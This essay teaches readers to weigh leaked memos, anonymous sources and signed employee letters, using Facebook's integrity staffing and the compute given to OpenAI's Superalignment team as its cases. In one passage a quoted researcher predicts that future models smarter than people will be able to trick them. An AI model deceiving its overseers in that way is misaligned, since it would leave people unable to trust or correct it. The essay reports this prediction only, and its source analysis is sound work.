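Records of what a safety team asked for and received rarely leave a company unless an employee copies them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and alleged that the company understaffed the teams that dealt with misinformation, hate speech and espionage. Facebook called this "integrity" work. It differs from AI alignment, but the arguments about its resources were much the same.

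A leaked document can prove that someone wrote certain words on a certain date for certain readers. One big advantage over testimony is that the author usually wrote it before the public dispute began. But employees can be as wrong in a memo as in an interview. Four questions help decide how much a document proves.

- Is it authentic and complete? Look for the whole text, and check whether the company disputes the wording or only the interpretation.
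- Is it a decision or a complaint? An approved budget shows what the company did, while a post on a message board shows what one employee thought or wanted.
- Who chose it, and from how large a collection? Someone who wants to expose a problem will mostly copy documents about that problem.
- What did they leave behind? The manager's reply, a later version or the full budget could change what the document means.

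### How the papers reached the public

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a 200-person team that protected against election interference, according to Fortune (2021). She resigned in May 2021 after spending weeks sifting through and copying internal research (Taipei Times, 2021). According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, she disclosed the documents to the SEC, her lawyers gave Congress redacted versions, and a group of 17 American news organisations reviewed those versions. Because all 17 read the same documents, their reports are not independent sources for what the documents contain.

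The documents are almost certainly genuine. Facebook (2021) complained that critics were using "data pulled from leaked documents" to create a false narrative, but it then explained what it thought the documents showed, which more or less concedes that they are real.

It is harder to know how typical the leaked documents are. Haugen wanted to change the company, so she may not have thought that, say, a memo approving 50 new reviewers was worth copying. The Washington Post partly got around this problem by obtaining other internal documents and interviewing dozens of current and former employees, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

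The same report describes the collection as a mix of presentations, research studies, discussion threads and strategy memos. Few of these record decisions. One exception was a set of minutes from April 2020, which Haugen described to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. Staff had given Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, a list of changes that would make the platform less likely to spread harmful posts. According to Haugen, he declined to remove one ranking feature in countries at risk of violence if doing so would lower the company's main measure of user engagement.

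She and a Wall Street Journal reporter guessed that he refused because employees' bonuses depended on that measure, but she stressed that this was only their interpretation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the record of the hearing). Minutes can prove that someone made a choice without showing why. This choice was also about product design, not the staff or money available for safety work.

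### Sophie Zhang's memo

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, wrote about resources more directly in a long memo. She posted it on Facebook's internal message board on her last day, after the company fired her in September 2020. Her team dealt with fake engagement, such as likes from fake accounts. Most fake engagement is ordinary spam, but she kept finding governments and political parties that used fake accounts against their own citizens.

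BuzzFeed News, which obtained the memo, reported that Zhang had found such activity in Honduras and Azerbaijan, and campaigns of various sizes in India, Ukraine, Spain, Brazil, Bolivia and Ecuador. She wrote that she was "trusted with immense influence" in her spare time. Facebook's leaders took nine months to act on the Honduran network, and the operators were back within two weeks. She didn't pursue the suspicious activity in Bolivia and Ecuador because she had too much else to do. When she asked the company to do more, she was told that "human resources are limited".

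BuzzFeed News did not publish the full memo because it contained personal information, so readers could see only excerpts. There may also have been more than one version. BuzzFeed News gave its length as 6,600 words, while The Guardian's *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics* gave it as 7,800. BuzzFeed quoted Zhang as writing about "the three years" she had spent at Facebook, while The Guardian's version of nearly the same sentence said "the 2.5 years". These differences don't affect her main claims, but anyone relying on the exact wording would want to know which version was later.

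Facebook had fired Zhang, officially for poor performance, which gave her a reason to attack the company. She had also turned down $64,000 in severance to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement. The memo's content is a stronger reason to believe her. She named countries and dates that Facebook could check, and Facebook had announced the Honduran takedown in July 2019. She also rejected bad intentions as the cause of the failures, and blamed a lack of resources and a tendency to concentrate on whatever might embarrass the company. Someone who only wanted revenge would probably have chosen a harsher explanation.

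Facebook replied that it had specialised teams working against coordinated fake accounts as their "full-time remit", and that they had removed more than 100 networks. This doesn't contradict Zhang, who was on a different team. She complained that the specialised teams were slow to take up the cases she sent them, and that nobody else was looking for such cases in most of the world.

Her memo is also only weak evidence that Facebook had too few safety staff overall. She wrote that her organisation concentrated on spam because there was so much more of it. On that account, Facebook had people who could have worked on political manipulation but assigned them to other work. The civic teams were short-staffed because of priorities within the integrity budget, and a larger budget might have gone to spam as well.

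The memo gives a reason to be cautious about internal documents in general. Zhang found that the best way to get attention was to post on the company's message board and build pressure there, rather than use the proper channels. If other employees had learned the same lesson, some of the alarming posts that Haugen copied were written to persuade, even though they were not meant for the public.

### Where the misinformation hours went

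According to the most quoted resource figure in Haugen's documents, Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false and misleading posts. They spent 2.8 million of those hours on content from the United States. That left about 0.4 million hours, or 13 percent, for the rest of the world, where the great majority of Facebook's users live.

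This figure is unusually good evidence because it measures work done rather than somebody's opinion of it. But it covers only the hours of employees and contractors, so it may leave out the more than 80 outside fact-checking organisations that Facebook says it works with, in over 60 languages. It also covers a year with an American presidential election. Finally, it applies only to misinformation. In another leaked document, US English accounted for 37.69 percent of spending on hate speech, so 87 percent can't be taken as the American share of all Facebook's safety work.

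The figure changed quickly as people repeated it. Haugen told the senators she believed that "like 87 percent" of misinformation spending "is spent on English", although only about 9 percent of users speak it. She had replaced hours with spending and the United States with English. The second change matters more, because any hours spent on English posts from Britain, Nigeria or India count toward the other 13 percent.

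Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years labeling or removing false* (2021) contains a bigger mistake. The Wall Street Journal had reported that, outside the United States, Facebook spent about three times as long on "brand safety" (keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike) as on misinformation. Business Insider dropped the words "outside the U.S." and put the comparison right after the American figure. A reader would conclude that brand safety took about 8.4 million hours, when the Journal's comparison implies about 1.2 million.

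Other documents described the gaps in more detail. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021) reports that Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari and Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages, and had no list of Afghan slurs for building automatic filters. Reuters found that the company knew it had hired too few people with the necessary languages and local knowledge, particularly for developing countries. A spokesperson answered that native speakers reviewed content in more than 70 languages, The Market Online reported, but that would be true even with only one reviewer per language.

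These papers support what Zhang had written a year earlier about the priority Facebook gave to the United States and Western Europe. The claims aren't the same, because Zhang was describing fake accounts and the papers mostly concern harmful posts. But Haugen copied records that other employees had made for their own purposes, so the papers are much better support than another interview with Zhang would be.

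### A plan to cut costs

In August 2019 an unidentified employee posted a document titled "Cost control: a hate speech exploration". It described hate speech as Facebook's most expensive moderation problem, because it required speakers of local languages worldwide. The employee suggested reviewing fewer user reports and making appeals harder, and wrote that "the cost reductions are coming no matter what we do" (Thalen, in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*).

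A strategy note put Facebook's spending on hate content review at over $2 million a week and included a plan to cut the cost of that capacity by 15 percent by the end of June 2019 to fund new initiatives, according to The Indian Express' *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*. The cut would save about $300,000 a week, or $15.6 million a year.

A spokesperson told both outlets that the document "does not advocate for any budget cuts", that Facebook had made none, and that the hours its teams spent on hate speech had risen every year. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a plan to reduce costs by 15 percent. The other two may be true, because managers often abandon plans before carrying them out.

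Costs can also fall while hours rise. The August post proposed doing "the same work but more cheaply". Suppose reviewers cost $20 an hour, so that $2 million a week buys 100,000 hours. If Facebook cuts the weekly budget to $1.7 million and moves the work to places where reviewers cost $16 an hour, it gets 106,250 hours. An employee can then report a 15 percent cut in spending, and a spokesperson a 6 percent increase in hours. Similarly, if Facebook moved money from human reviewers to software, the reviewer budget would shrink while total spending against hate speech stayed the same. To find out what happened, one would need to know how much Facebook spent on reviewers before and after June 2019.

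### What 40,000 people were doing

Facebook gave its main answer on resources in September 2021, a few days after the Journal began publishing stories based on the documents. Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $13 billion in this area since 2016 (Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021)). Wagner (2021) writes in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* that the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content, and that the company had reported over 35,000 in October 2019.

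These large numbers make it difficult to argue that Facebook neglected safety altogether. But the critics had complained about particular teams, problems and countries, and a company-wide total doesn't show how much went to each. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, the 3.2 million hours spent on misinformation in 2020 equal about 1,600 jobs, or 4 percent of 40,000. The 400,000 hours for content from outside the United States equal about 200 jobs, or half a percent, so Facebook could have had its 40,000 people and still have had few working on misinformation in other countries.

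The $13 billion spending total can hide cuts in the same way. Spread evenly over five years, it is $2.6 billion a year. A cut of $15.6 million in hate-speech review would be 0.6 percent of that, too little to notice in a rounded total. And because the total counts all spending "since 2016", it would keep growing even if Facebook halved its annual spending. Citing its 2023 report, Meta, as the company now calls itself, later gave a total of $20 billion, an increase of more than half, and around 40,000 people, nearly the same number as before.

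The Journal had reported that Facebook's systems removed only a low single-digit percentage of posts that broke its rules, according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. Facebook answered that hate speech made up only 0.05 percent of what people viewed, or 5 views in every 10,000. Both figures can be right, because the Journal's is a share of rule-breaking posts and Facebook's is a share of all views. If most posts are harmless, hate speech will be a tiny share of views even when the company misses nearly all of it. Neither figure shows how many people were working on the problem.

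Haugen's best first-hand evidence about staffing came from her last job at Facebook, on the counter-espionage team. She testified that the team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about at any time, and that even a basic detector would have found many more. As a result, she said, understaffed teams had little encouragement to look for problems. Facebook attacked her credibility by pointing out that she had worked there less than two years and hadn't worked on child safety, as Vice reported, but neither point casts doubt on what she saw on her own team.

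Nathaniel Gleicher, who worked on security at Facebook, responded that the public knew about Chinese and Iranian operations partly because the company had taken them down and reported them (The Washington Times, 2021). A team that handles one case in three will still have takedowns to report, so his answer is compatible with Haugen's account. She had also complained that Congress got no report of how many people did this work, and he didn't give the number in his reported reply.

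She gave two explanations for the shortages. Early in the hearing she described a cycle in which Facebook struggled to hire, so it understaffed projects, which led to scandals that made hiring harder. Later she said that a company making $40 billion a year had the resources to solve its problems and was choosing not to. Both could be partly true, but only the second is an accusation of starving safety work. Records of how many jobs Facebook opened, and how many it failed to fill, would help show how much each explanation accounts for the shortages.

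| Resource claim | How it stands | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation work went mostly to the United States | Borne out for 2020 | The hours of outside fact-checkers |
| Facebook had too few people with local languages | Borne out for some countries | Reviewers per language, by year |
| Political manipulation in smaller countries got little staff time | Largely borne out, though the details of the delays come from Zhang | A log of reported cases and who worked on them |
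| 87 percent of misinformation spending went on English | Not borne out, since the figure was for American content and counted hours | Spending by language |
| Facebook cut its budget for reviewing hate speech | Open: the plan existed, and Facebook denies any cut | Spending on reviewers before and after June 2019 |
| Counter-espionage staff could handle a third of known cases | Open: one well-placed witness | The team's caseload and headcount |

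### OpenAI's internal papers

The internal documents reported from OpenAI contain much less about resources. Its exit agreements are good evidence of what the company did because they were contracts. But they concerned employees' equity, not the chips or staff that safety teams received.

The best-known papers are memos that Ilya Sutskever wrote in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the board fired Altman. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of the screenshots he included came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He wrote another memo criticising Greg Brockman.

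Sutskever acknowledged writing the memo, so its authenticity isn't in doubt. But he wrote it to argue for removing Altman as chief executive, and he chose the evidence with that aim. The memo proves what he told the directors that autumn, and their decision to fire Altman shows that they took such concerns seriously. Some incidents may still not have happened as he described them, particularly where he relied on what Murati had given him.

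He was also co-leading the Superalignment team, so he was in a good position to know whether it was getting the promised compute. The public passages are about Altman's honesty and management, and give no figure for the team's chips. This omission is only weak evidence that the team had enough. A broken promise would have suited his argument, but OpenAI's four-year pledge was only a few months old, so there may not yet have been much to complain about. Leike's complaint the following May covered later months, and OpenAI's records of the team's compute for that period are not public.

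## Trace anonymous testimony to independent sources

The most detailed accounts of how much compute the Superalignment team received come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Readers can't look up their jobs, but they can still estimate how many people a claim rests on and how those people could have known it.

Sources are independent if each learned a fact without relying on the others. If a team leader tells five colleagues that the company has refused a request for chips, a reporter can find six people who say so, but only the leader read the refusal.

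### What newsrooms require

The Associated Press requires a manager to approve each use of an anonymous source and sets three conditions (AP, 2024). The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. It must be available only on condition of anonymity. The source must be reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge" of the information. AP's 2008 rules asked for a source in a position to have "accurate information" rather than direct knowledge, so a researcher's well-informed spouse could have met that requirement.

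AP routinely requires more than one independent source, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. It also wants reporters to describe an anonymous source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, give the source's motive.

In its handbook for journalists, Reuters (2008) calls anonymous sources "the weakest sources". Reporters must weigh each source's track record, position and motive, and they need special authorisation to run a story based on a single anonymous source. They may not write "sources" when they have only one, and they should try to disprove a story as well as prove it. They must name anyone whose opinion they report, because an unnamed source might be promoting a company whose shares they own.

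Other publications have their own rules, and readers can't see whether a reporter followed them. But the AP and Reuters rules are a useful standard for judging any article about an AI company.

### How a reporter tests a claim

Suppose a safety researcher tells a reporter that her company refused her team 500 chips in March. The reporter first needs to find out how she knows, as the ethics guide *Sources* recommends. If she only heard about it at lunch, the reporter needs to find whoever told her.

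Next the reporter looks for someone who learned of the problem independently of the first source. A teammate who heard her complain adds almost nothing, but an employee in the group that allocates chips would add a lot, because that group received the request.

A claim can spread widely without an independent source to support it. Ronan Farrow investigated Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that prominent executives repeated damaging claims about Altman's private life as common knowledge. He spent months looking into the claims and found no corroboration. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that rivals were promoting them, partly through dossiers that Elon Musk's intermediaries circulated.

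The reporter also asks for notes or messages from the time. An email refusing the 500 chips would establish the date, the amount and the stated reason without relying on anyone's memory. But records can conflict too. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a *New Yorker* article citing notes from the time that record Holden Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, voting against a change to its corporate structure. OpenAI produced minutes that recorded an abstention. To decide between them, a reader would need to know who wrote each record and when.

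Then the reporter asks the company about the specifics. "Did you refuse this team 500 chips on 12 March?" is harder to evade than "Do you neglect safety?", and the answer may change the story. Perhaps the company turned down every team that week, or supplied the chips in April.

Before publication, a fact-checker checks the details with the people involved, and a lawyer assesses which damaging statements the publication could defend in court. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he spoke to Altman more than a dozen times during the final fact-check. He told The Verge that some material didn't make it in because Altman argued persuasively that it was sensationalist, even if true. This vetting makes the published claims somewhat more credible.

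*Steven Holmes on Sources and Reliability* (2022) advises young journalists to judge sources by whether their past claims proved true. When readers can't do this because a source is anonymous, they can check the reporter's record instead. A commenter in *Questions raised about OpenAI leaders trustworthiness*, an online discussion of the *New Yorker* article, spent about 15 minutes on Farrow's earlier work and became slightly more wary. The blogger thezvi thought the article mostly fair and consistent with their own past reporting, but wrote that it tended to make things look suspicious.

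### What "familiar with the matter" leaves out

Willison's *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* explains how to read stories that rely on anonymous sources. Its example is a *New York Times* article about the feud on OpenAI's board in November 2023, in which nearly all the new details came from such sources. The main clue in such a story is the phrase that describes the source.

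| Phrase | What it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Familiar with the matter" | The reporter thinks the person knows something about it | Whether they saw it, read about it or heard about it, and whether they ever worked there |
| "Briefed on the discussion" | Somebody told them about it afterwards | Who told them, and how accurately |
| "On the call" | They heard the words themselves | Whose side they were on |
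| "With direct knowledge" | They took part or saw the evidence | Which parts of the story they know directly |
| "Worked on or closely with the team" | They were near the events | Which of the two, and in which months |

Reporters often describe a source vaguely to protect them. Calling someone "one of the two people who approve chip requests" would show readers how the source knows, but it could also let the company identify and fire them. A vague description gives readers less reason to rely on a source, but it doesn't mean the source is poor.

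The *New Yorker* article relies on second-hand knowledge when it reports that Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, privately said she believed Altman might eventually step down. The source is "a person briefed on a recent discussion", according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), and Simo disputes the claim. The reported remark passed through at least one other person before it reached the reporters, and a remark about what might happen can easily sound more certain when it is repeated.

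A single source may also describe the views of many people. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), "a source familiar" described a shift in thinking across the AI companies and "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. The phrase leaves unclear what the source was familiar with. One person may know what a few colleagues think, but can hardly know the mood at several companies.

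### Six sources on refused chips

On 21 May 2024, four days after Jan Leike complained publicly, *Fortune* published Jeremy Kahn's report on the Superalignment team. Kahn had about six anonymous sources, all "familiar with" the team's work. Some feared losing their jobs, so at least one was probably still at OpenAI.

All of the sources said the team never got close to the promised 20 percent. Between quarterly budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but the sources said the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

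These details make the report much stronger than a general complaint. Leike's posts didn't mention flex requests or McGrew, so the sources weren't just repeating what they had read that week. Kahn also named McGrew and Murati, which gave them both the chance to contradict the account. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to him.

The sources probably knew some parts of the story better than others. Members of the team would know that McGrew had refused a request, because he told the team. They would know about Murati's part in the decision only if they were in the room or somebody told them. Kahn doesn't say how many requests the team made or how many chips it asked for, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI refused modest or enormous requests.

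Five of the sources said the trouble got worse after the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work. On this account, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source disagreed and told Kahn that the team had faced the shortage from the start.

Kahn helped readers by reporting this disagreement over dates. People who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have agreed on the dates too, so the disagreement is mild evidence that the sources spoke independently. If the team was short of chips even while Sutskever was there to argue for it, his absence can't be the main cause of the shortage. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the team's allocation in autumn 2023 with its allocation the following spring.

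Nobody in Kahn's report disputed that there had been a shortage. That is the part a reader should rely on most.

### Four sources on 1 to 2 percent

Nearly two years later, in April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had "worked on or closely with the team" said it actually got between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team, who may have been one of the four, said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

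If the researcher is right, the percentage may overstate the team's share of OpenAI's computing power. For example, if the team had 2 percent of the company's chips, and each was a third as fast as the rest, it would have had only about 0.7 percent of the computing power. But if the four sources had already allowed for the speed of the chips, this correction would count the difference twice.

OpenAI disputed part of the account. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the words "OpenAI disputes this" follow a sentence about the researchers' belief that the company was reserving better hardware for work that made money, not the figure of 1 to 2 percent. It would therefore be wrong to write that OpenAI either denied or accepted the figure.

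The researchers' belief is also the weakest part of the passage. A researcher can see that the team's chips are old, but someone who allocates chips is better placed to know why. The safety team may have had old chips because OpenAI gave the newest ones to whatever would bring in the most money, or to training runs that needed a large group of identical new chips.

According to the article, Leike complained to Murati, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. This would be important if accurate, because an executive who planned to deliver most of the compute in the later years of the pledge could have just asked him to wait. But the passage gives no source for the conversation. Leike may have described it to the authors, since he spoke to them under his own name about another point. If so, the account is one participant's memory of what the other said.

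Readers can easily overestimate how well sourced the claims in a long investigation are. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, but the compute figure comes from four of them and the remark about old chips from one. The other interviews show that Farrow and Marantz worked hard, which is a reason to trust their choice of sources, but those interviews don't add witnesses to the compute figure.

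### Whether six and four make ten

If no source spoke to both publications, the two reports draw on about ten people, or eleven if the researcher who described the old chips wasn't one of the four. If Kahn's sources included everyone who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz about compute, the total is about six.

With only about 25 people on the team, the two reports probably share some sources. Two reporters who picked six and four members at random would share about one on average, and the real overlap is probably higher because people who talk to one reporter are more willing than their colleagues to talk to another. Both descriptions allow for sources outside the team, though. Someone from the group that allocated compute would add more evidence than several more team members, but neither report shows whether it had a source there.

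Even ten people may not be ten independent sources. Most researchers learn their team's share of the company's compute from a budget or their manager rather than by measuring it, and Leike, as co-leader, was the obvious person to tell them. The four may all have been remembering the same slide. Their agreement would still be good evidence if the slide's figure came from the company's own accounts, but the shared source would be a serious problem if the figure was Leike's guess.

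In 2024 one of Kahn's sources mentioned "1% or 2%" a year as a possible schedule for the first three years of the pledge. The 2026 report gave almost the same numbers for what the team had actually received. This may be a coincidence, or the source may have chosen the 2024 example because it was close to the truth. Some people may also have come to remember a hypothetical figure as a real one over two years of retelling. A budget document from 2023 or 2024 would rule that out.

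The reports are consistent but cover different details, which slightly strengthens the case that their sources are independent. Kahn's sources described requests and refusals, while the later sources described the amount of compute and the quality of the chips.

| Claim about the Superalignment team | Who told the reporters | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| It got nothing close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 | All of Kahn's sources; the later figure fits | Strong |
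| The leadership routinely refused it extra chips | Kahn's sources | Strong, but the number and size of the requests are missing |
| It got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute | Four people in *The New Yorker* | Fairly good as a rough range, but perhaps from a single origin |
| Its shortage worsened after November 2023 | Five of Kahn's sources, with one disagreeing | Open |
| Most of its compute was on the oldest chips | One researcher on the team | Plausible, but needs a second source |
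| OpenAI saved better chips for profitable work | Researchers' belief, which OpenAI disputes | Open |

Together, the first three claims are good evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than its members expected, but they don't show that the company never meant to keep its promise. Thezvi discusses the episode under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which is a stronger claim than any source for the figure made.

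### What two dozen sources can't show

In November 2026 Axios published a report with far more sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote that "many employees" no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates" had told Axios this, and some of the article's sources were outside the companies.

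The claim is about the opinions of a workforce, so two dozen sources are weaker support for it than they would be for a claim about one event. The article doesn't say how many employees "many" refers to, what share of the staff they make up, or how the sources split between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies employ thousands of people. Even if every source is truthful and well informed, the share of staff who hold the view could be 5 percent or 60 percent.

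Kahn's six or so sources mostly described something the company did, which a few good witnesses can establish. A claim about what most employees think needs a survey, or at least a count.

AP's ban on anonymous opinion doesn't quite determine whether a reporter should print an unnamed insider's claim that many colleagues think the company's models are unsafe. The insider is reporting what other people think, which is information the public has good reason to want. But sources know their own colleagues best, and a worried researcher probably has worried friends, so the claim may overstate how widely the worry is shared.

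The one researcher whom Mills quotes at length makes a more limited point, that if companies keep trying to build models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. This is a prediction about future models, and the quoted remarks don't include a claim that any existing model is too dangerous to release. Mills also reports that people with "direct knowledge of the implications" of releasing the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Nobody can have direct knowledge of the consequences of a release that hasn't happened. Those sources may know a great deal about the models, but their fear is a forecast of what executives will do.

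In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied that employees held these views. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The article is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but it contains no figures for safety staff, compute or budgets, so it can't show that either company starves its safety teams.

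### One report under many headlines

Several outlets repeated the Axios story. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) and Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) appeared the same day, and Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) appeared the next. Someone who searched for the story that week would have found several alarming headlines, all based on one set of interviews.

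The wording also changed. Axios had reported fear and debate, but Raw Story's headline described secret terror. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, dropped the word "many" from the summary under the headline, so "employees at Anthropic and OpenAI" in general seemed to have lost confidence. In the article's first sentence, Faisal wrote more carefully that employees were questioning whether the companies could release the models safely.

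The compute figure lost details of its sourcing in the same way. Tech Brew reported that the Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, "on the oldest hardware". It credited *The New Yorker* but left out that the figure came from four people, that the description of the chips came from one researcher, and that OpenAI disputed part of the account. The researcher had also said only that "most" of the compute was on the old cluster.

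A reader can trace a story by following each article's credit to the outlet it names, until an article credits nobody else. *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* describes guidelines that make this easier by requiring AP reporters to credit other outlets, in the body of the story, for information that AP hasn't gathered or confirmed itself. If a second outlet says it confirmed the story with its own sources, that is stronger evidence than a repeat, but its reporter may have called the same people.

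Denials also need to be checked against the passages they dispute. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, publicly disputed the *New Yorker* article's account of Altman's departure from that firm. Thezvi concluded that Graham had misdescribed the passage and that his objection didn't contradict it. A reader who saw only the denial might have trusted the whole article less, including the unrelated figure for compute.

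### When the outlet has an interest

Publications also have interests. David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, told WNYC Studios listeners that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI, as many publishers do. The deal gives Condé Nast a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so it can't easily explain a harsh article, though it would be a better reason to doubt a flattering one.

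OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, while Farrow and Marantz were checking their article. If a guest on the show says that OpenAI's safety teams have all the chips they need, listeners should treat the interview much like a company blog post, unless the guest gives figures that others can check.

Reporters can have interests too. Farrow told The Verge that he, like many other authors, belongs to the group suing Anthropic over its use of copyrighted books. That has little bearing on how many chips OpenAI gave a team in 2023, but readers would want to know about it if he wrote a similar investigation of Anthropic.

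## Weigh letters signed by many employees

Employees can publish a signed letter instead of talking to a reporter. Many signatures show that a complaint isn't one person's grudge, and a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once. But people usually sign because they agree with a letter overall, and few know firsthand that each fact in it is true.

Suppose 200 employees sign a letter stating that their company refused its safety team 500 chips in March. If three of them saw the refusal, it has three witnesses. The other 197 may have signed because they found those three credible, or because they already thought the company neglected safety.

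A few questions help decide how much a letter adds to one person's word.

- How many people could have signed, and how many did?
- Who drafted the text, and did the company have a hand in it?
- What did people risk or stand to gain by signing, or by refusing?
- How many signed anonymously? Readers have to trust that the organisers checked who they are.
- How specific is the text? A vague letter is easier to sign, so each signature on it means less.

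### The Right to Warn letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (June 2024) asked AI companies to let their staff speak more freely about risks. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, according to Platformer. Eleven of the 13 signers worked or had worked at OpenAI.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
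| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, although the company had begun releasing people from non-disparagement agreements 12 days earlier. They evidently thought signing openly could still hurt them. The prominent scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but their support isn't evidence about conditions inside OpenAI.

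The signers demanded that companies stop forbidding or punishing criticism about risks, and that they set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also demanded that staff be free to raise concerns in public if they protected trade secrets, and that companies not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

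The letter contains no figures for safety staff, compute or budgets. Its closest statement is that companies have non-public information about "the adequacy of their protective measures". The signers also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

Kokotajlo did complain about resources in a separate statement that day. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that the company "never made this pivot". This complaint wasn't in the letter, so the other 12 signatures aren't evidence for it. Neel Nanda, the only current Google DeepMind employee who signed, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers. He signed because he thought employees should have the right to warn.

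### The letter for Altman's return

Seven months earlier, far more OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Sam Altman. The board fired him on a Friday in November 2023, and by the end of that Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed the letter, which demanded that the directors resign and bring him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signer worked at OpenAI. But nobody seems to have disputed that most of the staff signed.

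OpenAI's employees signed their letter very quickly. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports around 500 signers at the outset and over 700 by Monday afternoon. The signers also complained that the board hadn't clearly explained why it fired Altman. They could tell that the firing was doing damage, but most of them couldn't judge whether the board's reasons were true.

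Ilya Sutskever is the clearest example. He had argued for Altman's removal in a memo and voted for it, yet he signed the letter days later. He wrote that he never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it (Fortune (2023)). His signature shows that he regretted the consequences, but it doesn't show that the memo was wrong.

Fortune's editor wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) that she understood one of the venture capital firms behind OpenAI had helped draft the employees' letter. Those firms stood to lose much of their investment if Altman stayed away.

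Employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, by the day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fail or to bring in less. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and The Information reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. Split equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although other shareholders could also sell.

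Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees about the letter. Some had felt pressure to sign, according to *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of the report. Signers had threatened to join Microsoft, but Microsoft had only verbally promised to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would replace their lost equity.

DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the letter's threat to resign "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. The letter did not commit its signers to leaving, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign" (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*).

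A few anonymous interviews can't show how many of the 747 signers were bluffing or felt pressured. At least one later told a journalist that they had changed their mind as more information came out, but we don't know how many others did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, was one of the few who didn't sign. He later said in an interview that there had been pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should resign, but disliked some details of the letter.

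The letter still isn't evidence about safety resources. A researcher who was short of chips could have signed to save their shares, or because, like Rosie Campbell, they feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. An executive would be misusing the 97 percent figure by citing it as proof that employees were happy with OpenAI's safety spending.

### What employees asked for in 2026

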